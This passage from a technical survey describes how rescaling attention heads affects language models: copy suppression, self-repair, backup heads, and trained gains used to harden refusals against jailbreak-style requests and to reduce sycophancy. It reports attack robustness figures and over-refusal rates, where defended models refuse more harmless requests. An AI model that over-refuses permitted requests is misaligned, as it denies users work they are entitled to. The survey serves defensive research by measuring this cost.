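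To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they stripped the head down. It could use only the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the scores of those words. They then compared the stripped-down head with full ablation of its direct effect on the output:

share explained = 1 − D_stripped / D_ablated,

where D measures how far the model's word probabilities move from their normal values. If ablation moved them by 0.100 and stripping the head down moved them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. The measured share was 76.9%. Limiting only what the head could output already brought the share down to 81.1%, while limiting only where it could attend left it at 95.2%. Most of what the account misses is therefore in the head's output, not in its choice of words to attend to.

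Copy suppression explains why the head looked harmful. In the sentences about Mary and John, the right answer is always a word from earlier in the sentence, so a head that opposes copying will always score badly. In ordinary text, copying is often a mistake. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the head lowers the score of a third "Adobe", which makes the correct word, "passwords", more likely. Adding more sentences to a test set in which copying is always correct cannot reveal this function.

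McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Most heads make GPT-2 Small more overconfident, and head 10.7 is the clearest exception. They also write that removing the head's direct effect leaves the model under-confident, but this contradicts their calibration result and is probably a slip. They warn that better calibration may be a by-product of copy suppression rather than the reason the head formed.

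### Why two dispensable groups can be essential together

Copy suppression is one cause of self-repair. Without the name movers, the model no longer predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads attend to that name less and lower its score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads. Backup heads respond in the opposite way, attending more to a name once the name movers are no longer copying it.

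With invented numbers, the contributions to the score gap might look like this:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated, no response | Name movers ablated, others respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative heads | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| Backup heads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Score gap | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.8 |

Ablating the name movers lowers the gap by only 0.2, although they were contributing 3.0. Ablating the backup heads from the intact model also lowers it by 0.2, if nothing responds to their loss. Each group seems nearly dispensable when ablated alone, but ablating both leaves only the negative heads, so the gap falls from 2.0 to −0.1 and the model can no longer do the task.

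Compensation is a problem for any policy that attenuates many heads after testing them one at a time, because the list of apparently unimportant heads may include both the head that performs a function and its backup.

Negative heads can also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 comes after head 10.7, so once 10.7 has lowered a word's score, 11.10 has less left to suppress. If an operator ablates 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses more. A trial ablation of 10.7 can therefore understate both the head's benefit and its apparent harm.

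### Self-repair beyond one sentence

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They gave the model factual prompts and ablated whole attention layers. In their examples, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20, and feed-forward layers that normally lowered the leading answer's score lowered it less. Most other attention layers hardly changed. On average, the compensation was only partial.

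Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved to single heads and general text. They define

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the difference. This self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across a million tokens, Pythia-1B partly compensated for the ablation of many of its heads. The same happened in other model families, mainly in the later layers.

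The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the loss, so ablating a head that had supported the right word raised that word's score. Such a head could look harmful on a small test set.

Normalisation provides part of the repair without any backup component. As in the earlier example, shrinking one part of the stream enlarges the rest. In the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, this effect occurs in isolation because no later head or feed-forward layer can respond. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they give 30% as its share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity, and they describe the estimate as a rough guide.

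The kind of ablation affects how much of this repair occurs. For one closely examined head, setting the output to zero shortened the residual stream on every token where the head mattered most, while swapping in the head's output from unrelated text did so on 91% of them. A gain below 1 also shrinks the output towards zero, so steering this way is likely to cause more repair than the gentler ablations that many researchers prefer.

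Feed-forward layers also provide part of the compensation. Some of their neurons normally cancel a portion of what a head adds. If the head adds 1.0 to a word's score and the neurons subtract 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects and lowers the score by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation, but they differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most compensation. An operator therefore can't prevent the compensation by switching off a fixed list of neurons.

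Not every head has a backup. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token receive little or no repair.

### Holding the backup heads at their normal values

These early experiments show that later components respond, but not how much worse the damage would be if they didn't. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They returned to sentences like the one about Mary and John and split the effect of ablating the name-copying heads into parts:

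fall in score gap = D − R − B − N.

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, R is the amount by which copy suppression weakens, B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten name-copying heads produced 0.97 of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression (R) and 0.51 from the other heads and feed-forward layers (B).

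They then repeated the ablation while holding the backup heads at the outputs they had in the intact model. A further run also held the copy-suppression heads. Later computation still ran as usual. To make the damage similar across models, they sometimes attenuated the last head on the list instead of ablating it. The table shows three of the models:

| Model | Contribution removed (D) | Fall in gap, all heads free | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with both groups held |
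|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablating heads that had contributed 0.80 to the right answer slightly improved the answer. An operator relying on trial ablation would have judged them slightly harmful. When both groups were held fixed, nearly all of the lost contribution reached the output.

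In the largest model, about two-thirds of the loss reached the output even when all heads could respond. The backup heads still limited the damage to the answer, since holding them fixed made the fall 50% larger. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, holding both groups fixed made the fall twice as large as D, presumably because other components also depend on the ablated heads.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that larger models offset less of the damage. If so, trial ablation should be less misleading in larger models, but a gain that seems harmless in a small model may do damage in a large one. The trend is uneven, though, since holding the backup heads fixed lowered performance by 0.84 at 2.8 billion parameters, 0.11 at 6.9 billion and 0.30 at 12 billion. These results all come from one type of sentence.

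Compensation can occur even when a head is only weakened. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the score gap fell by only 0.54. Compensation could similarly mute the effect of a moderate gain such as 0.5. If the operator then attenuates more heads, the damage may grow slowly at first, then suddenly once the backup heads are attenuated too.

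Their pruning experiment fits this. They ablated half of the heads in each model but spared the copy-suppression heads. When the ablated heads were chosen at random, the average repair was around zero. Removing half the heads also disrupts much else, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of missing backups, but the result may help explain why Katzy and colleagues' code models collapsed after losing hundreds of heads.

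The same risk applies to functions the operator never tested. Zhang and colleagues include safety among the behaviours that researchers try to improve through particular model components. If refusals of harmful requests depend on a few heads, general attenuation may make those refusals less reliable.

### When suppressing heads appear in training

A head's usefulness also depends on which other heads have already developed. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) followed the name task through the training of three Pythia models. Early in training, all three usually chose the wrong name for a period. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, although its general predictions were steadily improving.

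Heads that copied the repeated name, "John" in the example, were part of the cause. Replacing their outputs with averages improved the score gap by 0.80, from −0.75. The head that would later suppress "John" was barely active, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". A thousand steps later that share had risen to 85%, and the model was recovering.

To test whether this head mattered, Dahiya and Blondin copied its weights from the finished model into the early one. This closed 35% to 68% of the difference in score gap between the two models, depending on size, so the head is clearly important but doesn't explain the whole difference.

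This head lowers the score of the wrong name, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the score of the right one, so only 10.7 looks harmful on this task. An operator who attenuated heads simply because they suppress names would also weaken a useful head.

An internal state can also change from harmful to useful during training. Disrupting the residual stream at the second "John" improved the early 160-million-parameter model's score gap by 0.95 but reduced the finished model's by 4.12, because the finished model uses the repetition to find the right name. Labels such as "harmful" may therefore no longer hold after further training, so an operator should retest the heads after fine-tuning.

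A head can also switch from one strategy to another during training. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model to label handwritten characters. The model first copied labels from matching examples in the prompt and later relied mostly on memorised labels that also appeared in the prompt, using the same second-layer heads for both. Attenuating these heads to discourage one strategy would have weakened the other too, as with the heads that Li and colleagues found serving both memory and context.

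### Whether compensation also offsets amplification

Copy suppression suggests that the model also compensates when heads are amplified. If a gain of 2 on the name movers made the model predict "Mary" more strongly, head 10.7 should attend more to that name and lower its score further, which would cancel part of the amplification.

Rushing and Nanda found a related effect within single heads. They multiplied the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium by three and added it to the residual stream that feeds the same head. The head then contributed less to the right word, though some other heads contributed more when treated this way. This experiment changes a head's input and not its gain, but it shows that strengthening a signal can make a component that normally adds to it contribute less.

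The most direct evidence comes from experiments on whole layers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. They rescaled one layer's contribution and measured the next layer's response. Doubling the contribution increased the next layer's opposition, which grew roughly linearly with the scale. Removing the contribution could turn the opposition into support, most strongly in the early layers.

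The cancellation is selective. For a small change in a given direction, let λ be the next layer's response per unit of change. Applied to a gain on one head, their approximation gives

net change after the next layer ≈ (1 + λ) · (γ − 1) · O_h.

At λ = −1 the next layer cancels the change completely, at λ = 0 it leaves the change as it is, and at λ = 0.5 it increases the change by half. Patrawala and colleagues found that values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 in the strongest directions of a layer's output. So whether the next layer weakens or strengthens the effect of rescaling a head depends on what that head adds to the residual stream.

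The factor 1 + λ is the same for gains above and below 1. If λ is −0.5, a gain of 1.3 has the effect of a gain of 1.15, and a gain of 0.7 has the effect of a gain of 0.85. For small changes, this kind of compensation therefore affects amplification and attenuation equally.

The symmetry doesn't hold at larger gains. Above a gain of 2, the next layer becomes less able to offset the change, so a gain of 5 may have an effect past that layer where a gain of 1.5 mostly doesn't. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why some steering methods need extreme amplification, but they didn't test it. The weaker compensation would also make tuning harder, because an operator who raises the gain step by step could see little effect and then a sudden large one.

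A single head supplies only a small part of a layer's output, and its vector may lie mostly in directions that the next layer does not counteract. GPT-2 also lacks the layer-by-layer cancellation, so cancellation can't explain the recovery on the name task there. In models that do have it, the opposition grows as fast as the amplification at gains of 1.16 to 1.40, like those Lu and colleagues used. The heads they amplified may therefore have affected the output less than expected from the gains.

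## Learning which heads to turn up and which to turn down

The best gain for one head depends on the gains of the others, because later layers respond to every change. Testing heads one at a time misses this dependence, but training can adjust many gains together based on the final output. Causal Head Gating does this with gates between 0 and 1. Other methods also allow gains above 1, so training can amplify some heads and attenuate others without anyone first labelling them as useful or harmful.

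### One learned number per location

In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues trained gains that could push a small model towards either the right or the wrong answer to a question. Each location in the model had one learned number α, which set its gain:

γ = 1 + β · α.

The operator chooses β after training. The model is unchanged at β = 0, and it should prefer the right answer at β = 1 and the wrong one at β = −1. A location with α = 0.3 has a gain of 1.3 at β = 1 and 0.7 at β = −1.

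The training objective rewarded three properties:

- **Effective:** the desired answer outscores the other by a chosen margin, at both β = 1 and β = −1.
- **Faithful:** the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary stay close to their normal values.
- **Minimal:** a penalty on the size of each α keeps most gains at or near 1.

These multipliers had far fewer parameters than steering vectors, but they could be less effective. On GPT-2 Small, Stoehr and colleagues measured how far the model still favoured the undesired answer, where 0 is a perfect score and more negative scores are worse. On new capital-city prompts, the multipliers scored −1.57 and the vectors −0.12. A third version, which computed α from the activation it was about to multiply, scored −0.30. All three did badly on a differently worded template, scoring −2.66, −2.16 and −2.10 respectively.

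The largest model in these experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. But they were an early sign that a gain works better when it depends on the input.

Fixed gains can still be enough for a narrow task. Attenuating heads by hand brought one model to 56% accuracy at retrieval from long texts. *SEAL* then trained one gain per head on 50 made-up examples, which took less than an hour and raised the same model's accuracy to 80%. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, going from 42.5% to 42.3%.

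### A gain computed from the query

*AttentionSwitch*, a defence published in November 2026, uses gains to make models refuse harmful requests, including requests written to get past their safety training. The model's own weights stay frozen. For each chosen head, training learns a vector w, which is as long as the head's query, and a single number b. At every token of the prompt, the gain is

γ = exp[log 5 · tanh(q · w / √d + b)],

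where q is the head's query at that token, rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in it. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the gain always lies between 1/5 and 5:

| q · w / √d + b | Gain |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.21 |
| −0.5 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.10 |
| 2 | 4.72 |

The head gets a higher gain on harmful requests if w points in the same direction as the queries those requests tend to produce, and a lower gain if w points the opposite way. The gain can never reverse a head's sign or remove the head completely.

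Rescaling a head requires only d + 1 learned numbers, where d is the number of entries in its query. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads with d = 128, so rescaling 20% of the heads requires about 26,000 numbers.

The developers trained on either 30 or 120 prompts, half of them harmful. The target was a refusal in the model's usual style for harmful prompts and the unmodified model's answer for harmless ones. The harmless prompts therefore serve a similar purpose to the "faithful" term in Stoehr and colleagues' objective.

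The gains apply only while the model processes the prompt. Once it starts generating the answer, every head runs at a gain of 1. The intervention still has an effect because each new token attends to keys and values stored from the prompt, which the model computed from the altered residual stream. The gains at the last prompt token also influence the first word of the answer, which probably helps a lot, since refusals tend to open in a few standard ways. Restricting the gains to the prompt keeps generation fast, averaging 202 milliseconds per response compared with 197 for the unmodified models. But the gains can't adjust to what the model has already generated, for example when a long answer starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later.

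### Choosing heads and gains together

Training has three stages:

1. Learn w and b for every head, with all heads rescaled.
2. Give each head a selection score. At each step, add random noise to the scores, rescale the 20% of heads with the highest totals and leave the rest at a gain of 1. Update the scores and the gains together.
3. Remove the noise, keep the 20% of heads with the highest scores and train their gains a little longer.

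The noise gives heads just below the cutoff a chance to be tried. Updating the scores is harder, because a small change in a score usually leaves the top 20% the same and so has a derivative of zero. The developers write the gain that a head actually receives as

1 + m · (γ − 1),

where m is 1 for a chosen head and 0 for any other. When computing derivatives, they replace this all-or-nothing m with a smooth function of the scores. By the chain rule, the loss L then changes with m at the rate

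∂L/∂m = (γ − 1) · O_h · ∂L/∂O_h, added up over the prompt's tokens.

This is the gradient score from pruning multiplied by γ − 1, the change the method would make to the head. A very important head that already has the right strength gets a γ near 1 and therefore almost no credit. A harmful head gets credit if its γ is below 1. The score keeps the sign that pruning discards, and it measures each head with the others at their current gains.

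The selection of heads was fairly stable. When the developers repeated the training with three random seeds, any two runs shared 71% to 79% of their chosen heads, depending on the model, compared with 20% for random choices.

### Input-dependent gains mattered most

The developers tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,115 harmful prompts, two-thirds of them of kinds absent from training. They also compared versions of the method without one or both of its main features. The results are averages over the five models after training on 30 prompts. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refuses.

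| Heads rescaled | Gains | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| 20%, chosen jointly with the gains | Input-dependent | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| 20%, chosen beforehand | Input-dependent | 92.7% | 97.4% | 14.4% |
| 20%, chosen jointly with the gains | Fixed | 82.9% | 97.6% | 11.4% |
| 20%, chosen beforehand | Fixed | 80.8% | 97.3% | 11.0% |
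| All | Input-dependent | 92.3% | 97.4% | Not reported |

With joint selection, making the gains depend on the input added 13.7 points to the refusal rate. A fixed gain changes a head equally on harmful and harmless prompts, so the harmless half of the training data limits how far training can move the gain. This would explain why all the versions answered about the same share of harmless requests but differed widely on harmful ones. The benefit was 35 points in OpenChat-3.5, which normally refused only 43% of the harmful prompts, but 1.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B, which already refused 87%.

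Much of the success may therefore come from detecting harmful requests rather than from finding heads that are always good or bad for safety. The method can amplify a head on one prompt and attenuate it on the next.

The advantage of joint selection is smaller and depends on what it is compared with. Choosing heads beforehand barely beat rescaling all of them. But when the developers selected heads with the procedure from *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) and then trained the same kind of gains, the models refused 94.7% of harmful prompts. Joint selection therefore adds about 2 to 4 points. The developers report no run with a random 20% of heads, which would show how much the choice of heads matters.

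With 30 training prompts, the refusal rate rose from 77.6% when the method rescaled 1% of heads to 93.2% at 10%, peaked at 20 to 30%, and then fell. Overfitting probably explains part of the fall, since rescaling every head in Llama-3.1-8B means fitting about 132,000 numbers to 30 prompts. Consistent with this, the advantage of rescaling 20% of heads over rescaling all of them shrank from 4.3 points with 30 training prompts to 2.3 with 120.

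The developers do not report how many of the learned gains were above 1 and how many below, so we can't tell whether amplification or attenuation contributed more. Training one version with no gains above 1 and another with no gains below 1 would answer this. In another study, training used both directions about equally. When Yao and colleagues adapted a model 24 times in a row, their multipliers ended up between 0.43 and 1.57. However, these multipliers scaled parts of heads, and they were trained to help the model learn new subjects.

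### The cost in harmless requests

The share of harmless requests answered fell from 99.1% to 97.7%, so the number without a helpful answer more than doubled, from 23 to 58 out of 2,500. Over-refusal rose from 8.6% to 10.1%, an increase of about 18 responses out of 1,250, some of which could be due to chance. One of the over-refusal test prompts asks how to shoot a goal in football.

With 120 training prompts, the models refused 99.1% of harmful prompts, but over-refusal rose clearly, to 13.0%. The share of ordinary harmless requests they answered also fell further, to 96.8%. The extra training made the models more cautious overall as well as better at recognising harm.

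The average MMLU score stayed at 57.7% with either amount of training. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a fixed gain, because an input-dependent gain can stay near 1 on exam questions and move far from 1 on text that resembles a harmful request, such as a question about medicines or a violent scene in a novel. The other measures count refusals and unhelpful responses, so they could miss a moderate loss of quality in the answers the models still gave.

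Other defences impaired the models more. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same 30 prompts produced a refusal rate of 96.1%, but the models answered only 24.6% of harmless requests. With 120 training prompts, a defence that adds a learned embedding to the input of one middle layer had a lower over-refusal rate of 9.3%, but the models' average MMLU score fell to 54.6%.

The 96.6% refusal rate also overstates how well the defended models resist a determined attacker. They refused an average of 85.2% of prompts tailored to each model, compared with 59.2% for the undefended models in the same test.

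### Scaling each component of a head

Park and colleagues give every component of a head's output its own multiplier, applied just before the output projection. Unlike a gain on the whole head, this can change the direction of the output. For example, multipliers of 2 and 0.5 turn (1, 2) into (2, 1). In a head with 128 components, separate multipliers are almost as flexible as adding a vector within the head. The multipliers are the same for every prompt.

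The method targets one known weakness at a time. To find the heads involved, Park and colleagues compared harmful requests that a model wrongly answered with ones it refused. They used a gradient score averaged over many points between two runs of the model, which is less local than a gradient at a single point. They found 7 to 11 heads per model this way, then trained the multipliers on harmful prompts paired with refusals.

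These are the effects of the multipliers alone. The harmless prompts were difficult ones, chosen because models tend to refuse them.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 13% | 28.9% → 66.2% | 68.2% → 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 37% | 12.9% → 42.6% | 74.2% → 73.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 26% | 70.5% → 72.4% | 72.2% → 50.3% |
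| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 17% | 43.5% → 48.8% | 60.5% → 59.5% |

The unnecessary refusals are not surprising, because this stage of training included no harmless prompts and so did not penalise refusing them. The improvement may be overstated, since Park and colleagues appear to have tested on versions of the same 100 requests they used for training.

Their full method uses the multipliers only during training. With the multipliers in place, they fine-tune the model's weights to refuse, then remove the multipliers. This brought MMLU back to within 0.2 points of normal in all four models and cut the share of harmful requests answered to between 8% and 19%. But the models then refused 67% to 88% of the difficult harmless prompts.

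A control with random heads casts doubt on how much the selection contributed. Training multipliers on ten random heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut the share of harmful requests answered from 42% to 25%, more than half the reduction from the selected heads. It also did less damage than training the selected heads, with 43.3% of the harmless prompts refused and an MMLU score of 67.4%. The choice of heads mattered more under plain ablation, which gave a reduction of 4 to 13 points for selected heads and only 1 or 2 for random ones. When training can set every component, it can apparently produce useful behaviour from heads with no special connection to the problem.

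Whether it helps to give each component its own multiplier depends on the task. When *AttentionSwitch* tested this, the refusal rate was about the same, at 96.2%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.7% to 95.9% and over-refusal rose from 10.1% to 12.7%. In long-text retrieval, *SEAL* reports that training each component separately raised accuracy from 80% to 88% in the model described earlier. That difference is probably four answers, since the reported accuracies are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of 50 questions. *SEAL* also reports that removing just one of the 128 components of a harmful head provided most of the benefit of removing the whole head, while removing some of the others made retrieval worse.

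*AttentionSwitch* also includes a direct comparison with Park and colleagues' full method, which reached an average refusal rate of only 79.5% with 30 training prompts. This probably understates what the method can do, because the comparison trained the multipliers with a learning rate of 0.001, while Park and colleagues used rates of 0.05 to 0.1. With so few prompts and such small steps, the multipliers may hardly have moved from their starting values, which would explain why DeepSeek's refusal rate rose only from 61.7% to 62.1%.

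### Turning tokens up and down instead of heads

A single head can read both useful and misleading parts of a prompt, and rescaling the head strengthens or weakens the influence of both. This is a problem for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion without good reason, because the prompt may contain both the opinion and a document that contradicts it. In October 2026, He and colleagues proposed a method that reweights tokens rather than whole heads, suppressing attention to social pressure and amplifying attention to evidence.

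The model first runs once to quote the parts of the prompt that contain pressure and the parts that contain evidence. It then runs again to answer the question, with altered attention weights. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to pressure, 30% to evidence and 50% to everything else. With the settings for Qwen3.5-9B, the weights change in two steps:

| Step | Pressure | Evidence | Everything else |
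|---|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Multiply pressure by 0.3 and restore the total to 100% | 7% | 35% | 58% |
| Raise evidence by up to 50 points, to at most 70% | 3% | 70% | 27% |

Because the total is fixed, amplifying the evidence also takes attention away from the rest of the prompt, including the question itself.

In Qwen3.5-9B, the share of answers that followed an incorrect user fell from 24.5% to 6.0%, and the share that followed the supplied evidence rose from 50.5% to 60.2%. Applying the same changes to random tokens made both measures worse than in the unmodified model, so the improvement depended on which tokens were changed.

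He and colleagues also tested JuICE, Li and colleagues' method for rescaling selected heads over two runs. They measured the share of answers that followed the evidence minus the share that followed the user. Averaged over five models, this difference was 30 points without intervention, 32 with JuICE and 55 with token reweighting.

Reducing attention to the pressure tokens worked better than removing it entirely. When the tokens were fully suppressed, Qwen3.5-9B followed an incorrect user in only 1.9% of cases, but its accuracy when the user was right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%. With the multiplier at 0.3, accuracy was 97.8%. Amplifying evidence too much could also make results worse. When He and colleagues allowed evidence to take up to 90% of a head's attention, the model followed the user on 9.9% of prompts that contained both pressure and evidence, up from 5.5%.

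The evidence in these tests was deliberately false whenever it disagreed with the model's original answer, and He and colleagues scored the model as correct for following it. The results therefore show that the method makes a model rely more on documents than on the user's opinion, but not that it helps the model judge whether a document is true.
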